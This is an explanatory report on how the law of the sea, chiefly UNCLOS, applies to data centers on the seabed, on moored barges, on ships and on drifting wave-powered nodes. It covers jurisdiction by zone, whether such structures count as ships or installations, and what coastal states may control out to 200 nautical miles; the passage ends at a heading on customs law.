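# How the Law of the Sea Governs Data Centers on Ships and Platforms

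## What is being built at sea, and which states' rules could apply?

A data center houses servers that store data and run software, including AI models, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Almost all data centers are on land, and the state where they are located regulates them. Engineers have tested data centers at sea over the past decade, and since 2023 a few companies have begun building them there commercially. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026) make the engineering case in *Computing at Sea*: seawater cools the machines without using fresh water, wind, waves and tides can supply electricity nearby, and developers don't need scarce urban land.

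Which states can regulate a data center also changes when it moves offshore, depending on how far it is from the coast, whether the law treats it as a ship, where its owner registered it, and which people and companies run it. The main rules are in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Its drafters had ships, fisheries, oil rigs and seabed minerals in mind, and its text does not mention data centers. No court has yet ruled on a data center at sea.

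### The projects as of December 2026

Current projects and plans suggest four cases. A *seabed module* is a sealed data center on the sea floor with a cable to shore. A *moored barge* is a floating data center held in one place by moorings or a quay. A *computing ship* is a registered, self-propelled ship that carries a data center. A *drifting node* is a small uncrewed hull that makes its own power, computes on board and has no anchor.

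China has gone furthest with seabed modules. Beijing Highlander Digital Technology put its first one off the island of Hainan in 2023, at a depth of 30 to 40 meters. Chin and colleagues describe composite cables that carry both power and data between the module and the shore. HiCloud, which Highlander founded in 2020, built a second site off Shanghai, next to a wind farm.

Reports disagree about the Shanghai site's capacity. Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* relays accounts that the site reached full commercial operation in May 2026 with a stated capacity of 24 megawatts (MW). Covert Shores' *China deploys world’s first proper Offshore Data Centre* dates the opening to 15 May but puts the capacity on the seabed at 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned. Data Center Frontier also mentions a 2.3 MW first phase and a 24 MW second phase, so 24 MW is probably the design total and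 2.3 MW the capacity installed so far.

Outside China, seabed modules have been either experiments or permit applications. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in a capsule off Scotland's Orkney Islands for 26 months, with good results, but the company confirmed in 2024 that the project was over. According to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026), the Massachusetts company DeepGreen Holdings has applied for US federal permits to study tidal-powered modules off Eastport, Maine, and in Alaska's Cook Inlet.

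The largest designs are moored barges. In April 2026 Mousterian Corporation (2026), a developer of floating data centers, announced a partnership with the South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries. *SHI and M3 sign agreement to build 50 MW floating data center* (w.media, 2026) reports that by August the two companies had signed an engineering contract for a first moored deployment in the United States, with 50 MW of computing capacity. The contract covers design work, from the basic layout to production drawings. ABS (2026) is a classification society, a private body that checks ships against technical standards. It agreed to review Samsung's 50 MW design under its own rules and those of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, and gave a 200 MW version approval in principle.

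Samsung's 50 MW design can draw power from shore by subsea cable when moored in a port or coastal waters, or generate its own with fuel cells that run on liquefied natural gas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*. The head of a shipping company involved in the project praised its "unique advantage of mobility". A movable barge raises legal questions that a fixed structure does not, even if its owner never plans to move it.

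A much smaller moored data center is already afloat in Japan. NYK's *Parties Sign MoU to Realize Offshore Floating Green Data Center* (2025) describes the plan for a trial on a 25-by-80-meter floating pier off Osanbashi Pier in Yokohama, powered by solar panels and batteries. The shipping company NYK and its partners began the trial on 25 March 2026 and mean to run it for about a year to learn how salt and vibration affect the equipment. In October they announced a design for data centers moored at ordinary port quays, but MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) notes that they disclosed no site, capacity or timetable. Aikido Technologies, a San Francisco company, wants to build 10 to 12 MW of computing into a floating wind platform. Data Center Frontier reports that the company plans a 100-kilowatt trial unit for Norway in 2026 and a commercial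 one off the British coast in 2028.

Another Japanese project comes closest to a computing ship. In July 2025 Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL) agreed with Kinetics, an arm of the power-ship operator Karpowership, to turn a used ship into a data center. Data Center Frontier's *Kinetics and Mitsui O.S.K. Lines Launch Innovative Floating Data Center Platform* describes an initial plan in which a second vessel supplies the electricity. gCaptain reports that the ship is 120 meters long and measures 9,731 gross tons, with conversion due to start in 2026 and operation in 2027. MOL signed a separate memorandum with Hitachi in March 2026 to study more conversions. But MOL intends to moor its data center in port, so the converted ship would be used like a barge. None of these companies has announced a ship that would compute while sailing the high seas. That case, in which the choice of registry would matter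 most, is still hypothetical.

Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, specializes in drifting nodes. Its node is a steel sphere on top of a long vertical tube. Waves drive seawater up the tube and through a turbine, which powers sealed servers inside the hull. The surrounding water cools the servers, and results travel by satellite. The node has no anchor or engine. It uses wave energy to propel and steer itself so that it stays within a set operating area, according to the company's account in Turoczy (2026), *Portland's Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*.

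Panthalassa is well funded but has little computing power at sea. It raised $140 million in May 2026 and another $250 million in December, and in November it unveiled a factory in Vancouver, Washington, where it hopes to move from single prototypes to an assembly line, according to OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026). By early December, its current hull, Ocean-3, had reached its last stop before heading out to sea. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts Ocean-3's output at about 30 kilowatts. Ocean-4, planned for 2027 as the first commercial model, should produce about 200 kilowatts, so it would take 250 of them to match one of Samsung's 50 MW barges.

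Published figures for the hull's length differ. The Jerusalem Post gives Ocean-3 as 170 feet (52 meters) long and 25 feet wide. *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes structures of nearly 280 feet, TechSpot gives 278 feet, and Capacity gives the equivalent, about 85 meters. The earlier Ocean-2 was a 200-foot hull, according to The Daily Herald's *That mysterious floating object near Everett?*. None of these outlets explains the difference. The longer figure describes Panthalassa's nodes in general, while the 170 feet refers to a named hull at the dockside, so 170 feet is the better figure for Ocean-3. The difference has little legal significance for now because all these lengths are well above the 24 meters at which the international conventions on load lines and tonnage start to cover ships, if a node is a ship at all.

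Two other ventures want to run computers far from land. Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, announced floats that would each supply about 500 kilowatts from waves and sunlight, though the unit it tested at sea generated about 10 kilowatts. Ocean Power Technologies and Stratum Holdings have signed a nonbinding letter about putting computers on buoys.

Most of the activity is close to shore. The sites reported as running in 2026, off Hainan, off Shanghai and at Yokohama, are all in a port or in coastal waters. MOL and NYK plan to use ports, and Samsung and Mousterian plan a moored unit. Even Panthalassa tested its earlier prototypes in the Strait of Juan de Fuca, between Washington State and Canada's Vancouver Island. Only the drifting nodes and similar floats are meant for the open ocean.

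### How the law divides the sea

UNCLOS came into force in 1994 and has about 170 parties, including China, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It divides the sea into zones by distance from a *baseline*, which is normally the low-water line along the coast. Where the coast is deeply indented or has a fringe of islands, a state may draw straight baselines between outer points. Distances are in nautical miles, each 1.85 kilometers.

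| Zone | Extent | Position of the coastal state |
|---|---|---|
| Internal waters, including most ports | Landward of the baseline | Sovereignty, much as on land |
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) | Sovereignty, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage |
| Contiguous zone | Up to 24 nautical miles | Limited policing of customs, tax, immigration and health laws |
| Exclusive economic zone (EEZ) | Beyond the territorial sea, up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) | Listed economic rights and powers, which cover natural resources and energy from water and wind |
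| Continental shelf | Seabed beyond the territorial sea, to 200 nautical miles and in places farther | Rights over the resources of the seabed |
| High seas | Waters beyond every state's EEZ | No authority that comes from being the nearest coast |

Innocent passage is a right to travel through the territorial sea. Under article 18, the passage must be continuous and expeditious, and a ship may stop only for reasons such as ordinary navigation or distress. A foreign ship that stopped there to run servers would not be exercising this right.

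Where a continental shelf extends past 200 nautical miles, the coastal state has rights to the seabed's resources, but the water above is high seas. A module on the seabed could therefore come under different rules from a node drifting directly above it.

Where a state draws its baselines can matter as much as the distances. Covert Shores' coordinates for the Shanghai site fall inside the straight baselines China declared in 1996, which run through islands much farther out. In China's view, the modules are in internal waters, and Chinese law covers them about as fully as it covers a data center in the city.

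It is less clear which states' rules would apply to Panthalassa's nodes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) describes them as working hundreds of miles from any coast. The EEZ ends at 200 nautical miles, or about 230 ordinary miles, so the nodes could be inside or outside it. A node that steers itself could also cross the boundary.

### Which state, and with what power?

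On land, a state's authority depends almost entirely on territory. Very little of the ocean is any state's territory, so the law also has to rely on other links, such as a ship's registration or a person's nationality (Vrancken 2023, *10 things you need to know about State ocean jurisdiction*).

A state may regulate a data center at sea as a flag state, coastal state or port state. The *flag state* is the state where a ship is registered, which gives the ship its nationality. Its authority applies wherever the ship goes, and article 94 of UNCLOS requires it to exercise that authority effectively in administrative, technical and social matters. The *coastal state* is the state off whose coast a ship or platform lies, and its powers decrease with distance from the coast, as the table shows. The *port state* is the state whose port a ship is in or wants to enter. Ports are normally within a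 state's sovereignty, so it can set conditions for entry, and its leverage depends on how much the ship needs to enter.

Several states can hold authority over one vessel at once. Suppose a US company owns a computing ship registered in Panama, runs it 100 nautical miles off Portugal and has it repaired in Spain. Panama is the flag state, Portugal the coastal state and Spain, during the repairs, the port state. The United States still has authority over the company and any Americans on board. Vrancken argues that no part of the ocean is really beyond national jurisdiction, because at least one state always has some authority over what happens there. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim of Del Complex, an art project that in 2023 advertised an offshore computing barge as a sovereign state.

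A state can have one kind of authority over an activity without having the others. The *power to prescribe* is a state's authority to make its law apply to a person, ship or activity. The *power to enforce* is its authority to board, arrest, seize or prosecute. Vrancken also distinguishes the power of courts to settle disputes. He gives the example of a person who carries out illegal sonar surveys from a foreign ship. A coastal state may arrest that person, even a foreigner, if the ship is in its territorial sea. It may not arrest one of its own citizens for the same conduct on a foreign ship in another state's EEZ, although it may make that conduct a crime for its citizens.

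The same split would apply to computing. A state could forbid its nationals to train a certain kind of AI model anywhere in the world, including on a foreign ship in mid-ocean. But its coast guard generally could not board that ship without the flag state's consent. The state would have to wait until those nationals came home, or act against the company's offices and bank accounts in its own territory.

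Vrancken also observes that most states use much less of their authority at sea than international law allows, and that a court cannot punish conduct that no legislature has prohibited. An offshore data center might therefore escape a rule simply because no legislature has written the rule to apply there. A legislature can fix that without any change to the law of the sea.

The Jerusalem Post repeats a claim from the *Wall Street Journal* that the Ocean-3 needs no permit because it is not tethered or anchored. It may well not need the permits required for a subsea cable or a structure fixed to the seabed, but a state could still have the right to regulate it. That depends on where the node is, where it is registered, who operates it, and whether the law classes it as a ship or an installation. Whether it is anchored is at most one of the relevant facts.

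### Due regard

States that share a stretch of water owe one another *due regard*, meaning each must take proper account of the others' rights when using its own. On the high seas, article 87 applies this duty to every state that exercises a freedom such as navigation. In the EEZ, article 56 requires the coastal state to have due regard to other states' rights, and article 58 requires other states to have due regard to the coastal state's rights and to comply with the laws it validly makes there.

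The treaty does not define the phrase. The fullest guidance comes from a 2015 arbitration between Mauritius and the United Kingdom over a marine reserve around the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. The tribunal declined to set one rule for all cases. It held that how much regard a state owes depends on the nature and importance of the other state's rights, how badly the activity would impair them, how important the activity is, and whether there are alternatives. In most cases the state must at least consult the other state. The United Kingdom lost on this point because it had not consulted Mauritius adequately.

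One 30-kilowatt node in the Pacific would hardly raise an issue under this duty, but a few thousand across a fishing ground or shipping route might. The flag state would then have to show that it had weighed the effect on others. The duty applies to states and not directly to companies, so a fishing fleet with a complaint would normally need a government to take it up.

### The United States and the treaty

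The United States, home to Panthalassa and the planned site of the first Samsung–Mousterian barge, is not a party to UNCLOS. President Reagan declined to sign it in 1982, mainly because of its rules on deep-seabed mining. In 1983 he announced that the United States would follow the treaty's provisions on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, and claimed a 200-nautical-mile EEZ. Negotiators revised the mining rules in 1994, and President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, which has never approved it.

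American governments have since treated much of UNCLOS as *customary international law*, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as binding. The United States also remains a party to the 1958 treaties on the territorial sea, the high seas and the continental shelf. The zones and the three state roles therefore work in much the same way off Oregon as off Japan. The remedies differ, because UNCLOS lets one party take another to a court or tribunal over many kinds of dispute without fresh consent. A government with a grievance about an American-flagged node could not use that procedure against the United States.

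## Is a floating data center a ship or an installation?

UNCLOS has separate rules for ships and installations, but it defines neither word. It uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably, and article 60 refers to "artificial islands, installations and structures" without explaining how they differ from ships.

The classification matters most in the EEZ. A foreign ship has freedom of navigation there and is mainly under its flag state's jurisdiction, whereas an installation generally needs the coastal state's permission and is under that state's jurisdiction. A Panamanian-registered data center 100 nautical miles off Portugal could therefore be mainly under Panama's jurisdiction or mainly under Portugal's, depending on how it is classified. The classification matters less in the territorial sea, where Portugal would have sovereignty either way. On the high seas, a ship is under its flag state's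 authority. States may build installations there too, but UNCLOS's detailed rules on installations cover only the EEZ and the continental shelf. Picano and Niyato conclude in *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing* that these rules apply farther out only by analogy.

### How other treaties define a ship

Several shipping treaties define "ship". Most of them come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and each definition fits its treaty's subject.

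| Treaty | Subject | What counts as a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations (1972) | Avoiding collisions | Any watercraft that serves, or could serve, as transport on water |
| MARPOL (1973, modified 1978) | Pollution from ships | Any type of vessel at sea, including submersibles, floating craft and fixed or floating platforms |
| UN registration convention (1986, not in force) | Conditions for registering ships | Self-propelled seagoing vessels of at least 500 tons that carry goods or passengers in international trade |
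| SUA Convention (1988) | Violence against shipping | Any type of vessel without a permanent attachment to the seabed |
| Nairobi Convention (2007) | Removal of wrecks | Any type of seagoing vessel, including floating platforms, unless they are on location exploring for or producing seabed minerals |

A moored barge full of servers is a ship under MARPOL but not under the 1986 convention. Neither definition determines whether it is a ship under UNCLOS. MARPOL's definition includes even fixed platforms so that its discharge rules cover oil rigs, but that doesn't give a rig standing on the seabed a right of innocent passage. UNCLOS lists vessels and platforms separately in its definition of dumping, which suggests that its drafters did not think of a platform as a kind of vessel.

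### The features that lawyers look at

Without a definition, lawyers argue from six features of a hull: self-propulsion, capacity to navigate, attachment to the seabed, permanence, purpose and registration.

Self-propulsion is the easiest criterion to check. McDonough Monroy, a researcher at Ghent University's Maritime Institute, took Del Complex's advertised computing barges at face value and argued that propulsion could make them ships rather than artificial islands. But propulsion can't be a strict requirement. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, generally exempts "ships not propelled by mechanical means", and the exemption would be pointless if craft without engines were not ships.

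McDonough Monroy also suggests that a barge might be a ship if it can navigate "with the aid of other vessels". Almost anything that floats would pass that test, because a tug could pull it. The test is more useful if "capacity to navigate" means that the hull can hold a course and withstand a sea passage.

Attachment to the seabed suggests that a data center is an installation only if the attachment is permanent or close to it, because a ship at anchor is still a ship. A protocol to the SUA Convention protects "fixed platforms", which it defines as artificial islands, installations or structures permanently attached to the seabed for resource extraction or other economic purposes. A seabed module could fit that description. A barge on moorings is harder to classify because no treaty specifies how many years in one place make an attachment permanent.

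When classifying a floating structure by its purpose, it makes more sense to ask whether traveling over water is part of its work than to start from transport, as such tests usually do. Tugs, icebreakers and cable layers are all ships, even though they carry little or no cargo. A cable layer has to move to lay cable, but a data barge can do its whole job without moving.

Registration shows that one state regards the hull as a ship. *The FPSO Is it a ship*, on floating oil production units, describes registration and a flag as long essential to a merchant ship's legal status. But a register entry can't decide for other states whether the hull is a ship. Otherwise, the owner of a fixed platform could escape the coastal state's jurisdiction by registering it as a ship.

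### Rigs that change status

The oil industry has dealt with this problem for decades. A jack-up rig floats to a drilling site under tow, lowers its legs to the seabed and lifts its deck clear of the water. The rig floats away again when the well is finished. The Nairobi Convention treats a floating platform as a ship while it travels but not while it drills.

States have disagreed about the legal status of drilling rigs even when the rigs are moving. In 1991 Finland took Denmark to the International Court of Justice over a planned bridge across the Great Belt, a strait leading out of the Baltic. Finnish yards built drilling rigs too tall to pass under the bridge. Denmark disputed that the right of passage covered such rigs, and the two governments settled in 1992 before the court decided the case.

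Floating production, storage and offloading units (FPSOs) are a closer match for a data barge. Many are converted tankers that stay over one oil field for years, processing and storing what the wells produce. HFW's *FPSO legal and regulatory issues* (2012) sorts floating units into three groups. The first is self-propelled, ship-shaped craft that navigate regularly without any permanent or semi-permanent attachment. An FPSO may have the right shape and even an engine but fall outside this group because it does not navigate regularly.

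The IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills, had to decide which craft they cover. Their main treaty defines a ship by its carriage of oil in bulk as cargo. Their guidance, *Consideration of the definition of ‘ship’* (2016), puts craft used for exploration or production in a separate category but cautions that it is not an authoritative reading of the treaties. In a later review, the law firm HFW found that courts and convention bodies still took ad hoc approaches to offshore units. HFW considered the units' status unclear under the treaties on ship arrest and on limits to shipowners' liability.

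When a hull starts work on location, it can be understood either to stop being a ship or to remain a ship on its register while also becoming an installation for the purposes of article 60. The second reading fits practice better, since mobile rigs commonly keep their flags while they drill.

A recent ruling under UNCLOS gives that reading some support. In *Dispute Concerning Coastal State Rights in the Black Sea* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 22 April 2026), Ukraine complained that Russia had seized two jack-up rigs in the Black Sea, the *Tavrida* and the *Sivash*, and put them on its own register. According to Babel's *The arbitration tribunal has ruled in the Kerch Strait and two seas*, the tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction over the seizure but could consider the new registration, and found that every state may grant or withdraw its flag for ships, including floating platforms.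 The law firm Aceris Law reports that Ukraine lost its claim over the reflagging. If a rig that stands on the seabed to work can have a flag, a flag alone doesn't prove that the rig isn't an installation.

Not all the rules for oil units apply to data centers. The exception in the Nairobi Convention covers only platforms that explore for or produce seabed minerals, so a floating data platform on location would still be a ship under that treaty, even if the coastal state regarded it as an installation under UNCLOS.

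### *Lozman v. Riviera Beach*

In 2013, the US Supreme Court considered whether an unpowered floating home was a vessel. Fane Lozman had his home, a two-story plywood structure measuring 60 by 12 feet, towed about 200 miles within Florida, then between marinas, and finally another 70 miles to a marina owned by the city of Riviera Beach. The city later sued the home itself under admiralty law, which is possible only against a vessel, and won about $3,000 in dockage fees. An appeals court agreed that the home was a vessel because it could float and move under tow.

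The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2. A federal statute defines a vessel as any craft or man-made object used, or "capable of being used," for transport on water. Justice Breyer read "capable" in a practical sense in the Court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw. A washtub can float and carry things, he wrote, but it isn't a vessel. A structure qualifies only if a reasonable observer, judging by how it is built and what it does, would think it "designed to a practical degree" for transport over water.

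Lozman's home failed that test. It had no rudder or engine, its flat rectangular bottom sat ten inches below the water, and it depended on land for electricity. The lack of an engine was not decisive by itself. Breyer compared two unpowered structures from earlier cases, in which the court had held that a dredge was a vessel but a wharfboat, a kind of floating dock, was not. The dredge regularly carried workers and equipment over water, although that was not its main function, while the wharfboat had no transport function.

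Breyer excluded evidence of an owner's private intentions because owners could manipulate it. He also accepted that status can change, so that even the liner *Queen Mary* might stop being a vessel if its owner connected it permanently to the land as a hotel. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules houseboat not a vessel under maritime law* (2013) reports that Justice Sotomayor agreed with much of this in dissent but called the "reasonable observer" test novel and unnecessary.

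A moored data barge would probably fail the *Lozman* test if it made one trip under tow and then stayed at its quay. The opinion separates cargo from "mere appurtenances", and servers that never leave the hull look more like Lozman's furniture than like cargo, though an owner might argue that the barge carries thousands of them. The answer could change if the barge regularly took its equipment from port to port, as the dredge did. Samsung's partners have promoted the design's mobility, but how they use the barge will matter more than how they market it.

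American courts would apply *Lozman* to questions of federal maritime law about the barge that Samsung and Mousterian plan to moor in the United States, but the case doesn't settle the meaning of UNCLOS. Breyer was interpreting an American statute, partly in light of the purposes of other American laws, such as allowing a debtor's vessel to be seized before it sails away. An international tribunal would start from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It could treat one country's judgment as evidence of how states use the word "ship", but not as binding, and the United States isn't even a party to UNCLOS.

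The two laws also use the classification for different purposes. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether the home was a vessel, and once it found that it was not, it did not need to classify the home as anything else. Under UNCLOS the classification divides authority between governments, and a structure that fails the American test for a vessel is not automatically an installation under article 60. The American test is closer to the collision regulations, which define a vessel in almost the same words as the American statute.

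### Floating nuclear power plants

The nearest analogy to a data barge is a floating nuclear power plant. Lawyers have been arguing about those since the 1970s, because such a plant can cross the sea like any other barge and then stay in one place for its whole working life. Under an American plan from that decade, a Florida yard would have built reactors on steel barges, and tugs would have towed them to New Jersey, where a breakwater of concrete caissons would have enclosed them.

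The only floating nuclear power plant now operating is the *Akademik Lomonosov*, at Pevek on Russia's Arctic coast. Russia registers it as a ship and requires both a license from its nuclear regulator and certificates from its maritime regulator. Other governments haven't agreed on a classification. At a 2023 symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an IMO representative asked whether SOLAS applies to a plant that tugs have to move. SOLAS generally covers mechanically propelled ships on international voyages, so it might not cover a towed plant or one that never leaves its own country.

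The IAEA's legal office took the view that a floating nuclear plant in a fixed position, whether at a dock or at anchor, is an installation for nuclear liability purposes. Some lawyers would extend this approach to the law of the sea. They argue that a plant operating in a fixed position in the EEZ is an installation whatever its flag, so the coastal state regulates it. While the plant is travelling, the flag state is responsible for it if it is a ship.

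That reasoning suits a moored data barge well. In 2013 the IAEA described transportable nuclear plants as movable units that neither produce energy in transit nor power their own movement. A data barge that shuts down for the tow and starts computing at its berth is similar. A drifting node differs because it computes and generates power while it moves.

The analogy is also limited because computing has no treaty comparable to those for nuclear material, which assign duties according to where the material is and which state controls it. Those treaties give governments a strong reason to hold the coastal state responsible. A coastal state that claimed authority over a data barge would have to rely on UNCLOS alone.

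### Can a hull without a crew be a ship?

A drifting node has nobody on board, but it may still be a ship under UNCLOS. Although article 94 requires flag states to ensure that each ship has a qualified master and officers and a suitable crew, it doesn't define a ship. Article 29 does include a crew in its definition of a warship, and that requirement would add much less if every ship needed a crew to be a ship.

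The IMO has accepted that a ship can operate with nobody aboard. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to the IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session*.

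The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is little help in deciding which uncrewed objects are ships. It defines an autonomous ship as "a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction", so the definition can apply to a floating data center only if the data center already counts as a ship.

The code's scope creates further obstacles. It covers cargo ships that come under the first chapter of SOLAS. SOLAS counts every ship that isn't a passenger ship as a cargo ship, so a node doesn't have to carry cargo to qualify as one. But the chapter generally applies to mechanically propelled ships of at least 500 gross tons on international voyages, meaning voyages from one country to a port in another. A node that left Washington State, computed in the mid-Pacific and came back to Washington would not have made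 an international voyage. It is also unclear whether a hull that moves by wave energy is mechanically propelled, since a sailing ship is not.

Governments can still use the code as a model. The IMO invites them to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships under 500 gross tons, and a flag state could write similar requirements for nodes into its own law. Under the code, the flag state's administration or an organization it recognizes would issue the safety certificate. The certificate would show how that flag state treats its nodes, but it would not oblige a coastal state to agree that they are ships.

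The code must also conform to UNCLOS, as its preamble acknowledges. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), based on an advanced draft, found that the code left important points of that relationship open. For example, if an autonomous ship's sensors unintentionally collect information about the coast, the coastal state might argue that the ship's passage is no longer innocent. Friedman also saw a tension between the code's definition of autonomy and its requirement for human oversight. An operator running nodes under the code would therefore need people ashore who could supervise them.

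### What a classification society's approval establishes

The classification society ABS has given Samsung's 200 MW design approval in principle, which means that engineers reviewed the concept against the relevant technical rules and found no fundamental obstacle. The approval is useful to investors and insurers and can guide the detailed design, but it is not a final safety certificate. ABS still has to review the detailed plans and inspect the hull before it can class the finished unit.

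A classification society's approval in principle does not make a floating data center a ship. These societies have rules for ships, barges, drilling rigs and floating production units, so a society can class a hull that a coastal state treats as an installation. A society may issue safety certificates on behalf of a flag state, but only with that state's authorization. Approval in principle does not register the hull, grant a permit to moor it or bind a court.

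### Applying the tests to the four cases

A seabed module is most clearly an installation because it rests on the bottom, has a cable to shore and cannot navigate. A moored barge is harder to classify because it arrives as a floating craft and may leave as one. The practice on oil rigs and the argument about nuclear plants both support treating it as an installation while it operates at a fixed site in the EEZ, even if it remains registered as a ship.

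A computing ship at sea meets every test for being a ship except having a transport purpose, which many ordinary ships also lack. Its status would become less certain if it stopped sailing. The used ship that Mitsui O.S.K. Lines plans to convert could still count as a ship in port as long as it can go to sea. If the owner removed its engines and connected it permanently to the quay, it would resemble the *Queen Mary* in Breyer's example.

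The drifting node is the hardest to classify. It can propel and steer itself, which favors calling it a ship, but it carries neither cargo nor passengers and stays within an operating area instead of traveling between ports. Picano and Niyato think it fits the treaty's categories poorly and leave open whether it belongs in a third one. UNCLOS's rules on marine research are a partial precedent because they cover "installations or equipment", which could include a drifting instrument buoy. However, a commercial data center is not research equipment, and a buoy that only drifts, unlike the node, does not navigate. On balance, a node that can reliably steer is better described as a ship.

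| Test | Seabed module | Moored barge | Computing ship | Drifting node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propulsion | No | Usually no | Yes | Yes, by wave energy; contested whether this is "mechanical" |
| Capacity to navigate | No | Under tow; contested whether this is enough | Yes | Steers within an area; contested whether this is enough |
| Attachment to seabed or quay | Yes | Yes, while working | Only at anchor or in port | No |
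| Permanence in one place | For its working life | Often years; contested how long is enough | No, unless it stops sailing | No |
| Transport purpose | No | No, unless it regularly moves equipment | Not its main purpose | No; contested whether this matters |
| Registration as a ship | Unlikely | Possible, but not decisive | Yes | Possible, but not decisive |
| **Best answer under UNCLOS** | **Installation** | **Installation while working at a fixed site; contested** | **Ship; contested if it stays moored for years** | **Ship if it can steer; contested** |

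## What may a coastal state control within 200 nautical miles?

A coastal state's authority is almost complete near the shore and shrinks in steps farther out. Within 12 nautical miles the state has sovereignty, which article 2 of UNCLOS extends to the water, the air above it and the seabed below. Beyond that, the state has only the powers the treaty gives it, which may or may not cover a data center.

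### In the territorial sea

A state can treat a data center in its territorial sea much like one on land. It can require planning consent, tax the operator, apply its privacy and labor laws to the work on board, or refuse the project. This applies to a seabed module, a moored barge and a foreign computing ship at anchor.

The main limit on this authority is the right of innocent passage, which article 17 grants to the ships of all states. This right doesn't protect a data center that stays in place to operate. Article 18 covers only ships that are crossing the territorial sea or going to or from a port, and stopping for months to run servers would not be incidental to a voyage, because the servers would be the reason for being there.

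A computing ship that kept moving through the territorial sea could still fall outside the right of innocent passage. Under article 19, passage is innocent only if it doesn't prejudice the coastal state's peace, good order or security, and the article lists twelve activities that make it prejudicial. The list includes fishing and survey work and ends with "any other activity not having a direct bearing on passage". Training an AI model for a customer ashore has no direct bearing on passage, but neither does running a cinema on a cruise ship, and states let cruise ships through. A ship that crossed at normal speed with its servers running would probably pass without trouble, though a coastal state that objected could rely on the wording of article 19. Article 25 lets a state take the necessary steps in its territorial sea to prevent passage that is not innocent.

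The coastal state also keeps some criminal authority over ships in innocent passage. Under Article 27, it should not make arrests on a passing ship over a crime committed on board during the passage, except in certain cases, such as when the consequences of the crime extend to the coastal state. That exception would cover someone who used a passing ship's servers to defraud people ashore.

### Articles 56 and 60: the coastal state's powers in the EEZ

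Article 56 gives the coastal state two kinds of authority in the EEZ. It has *sovereign rights* over natural resources and over other activities that exploit the zone economically. The article's example of such an activity is generating power from water, currents and wind. The state also has *jurisdiction*, as other articles of the treaty provide, over installations, marine scientific research and the protection of the marine environment. Its jurisdiction over environmental protection may cover the heat that a data center releases.

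Sovereign rights are stronger than jurisdiction. Sun (2025), in *Competing Uses of the Exclusive Economic Zone*, traces the phrase "sovereign rights" to the earlier law of the continental shelf, where it meant all the rights a state needs to use the resource, including the power to prevent and punish violations. A coastal state can therefore write rules for offshore wind farms, decide who may build them, and shut down any that have no permission.

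Article 60 gives the coastal state the exclusive right to build, authorize and regulate artificial islands of any kind, installations for the purposes in article 56 "and other economic purposes", and any installation that may interfere with its rights in the zone. A commercial data center has an economic purpose in the ordinary sense. An operator could argue that the purpose must relate to exploiting the sea, but article 56 already covers such purposes, so the phrase "other economic purposes" would then add almost nothing.

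The wording of UNCLOS does not give the coastal state control over every installation in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ). At the conference that drafted the treaty, a number of delegations, many of them African, proposed giving the coastal state control over all installations in the zone, whatever their purpose, but the conference did not adopt their proposals. A foreign navy's seabed data center has no obvious economic purpose, so the coastal state might have to show that the data center interfered with its rights, such as fishing or drilling. States still disagree about military installations in the EEZ.

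Once a data center counts as an installation under article 60, the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over it, "including" jurisdiction over customs, tax, health, safety and immigration. Portugal could charge duty on servers delivered to a barge moored 100 nautical miles offshore, require visas for the technicians and send fire inspectors. Commentators generally read "including" to mean that the list is not exhaustive, so criminal and environmental law can also apply on board. On that reading, Portugal could also apply its data protection law or the European Union's AI rules under article 60, if the legislation itself extended that far offshore.

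Much domestic law stops at the edge of the territorial sea unless a legislature or a court extends it. In *Salemink* (2012), the European Court of Justice considered the case of a man who worked on a gas platform on the Dutch continental shelf and lost his Dutch disability insurance after he moved to Spain. The court treated the platform as Dutch territory under EU social security law. It reasoned that a state that benefits economically from its shelf cannot avoid the EU rules that protect workers there. The judgment concerned platforms that exploit natural resources, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover a data center.

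Article 60 also allows *safety zones* around installations, normally of no more than 500 meters, which all ships must respect. A zone of that radius around one barge or other small structure covers about 0.8 square kilometers. Separate zones around the 250 moored wave units needed to match a 50 MW barge would close nearly 200 square kilometers to other ships. The coastal state may not put installations or their safety zones where they could interfere with recognized sea lanes essential to international navigation. Ships get no safety zone, so an operator who claims that its hull is a ship gives up this protection.

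The coastal state must also give notice of the installation, maintain permanent warnings of its presence, and ensure that disused structures are removed as far as safe navigation requires.

### Customs law and the *Saiga*

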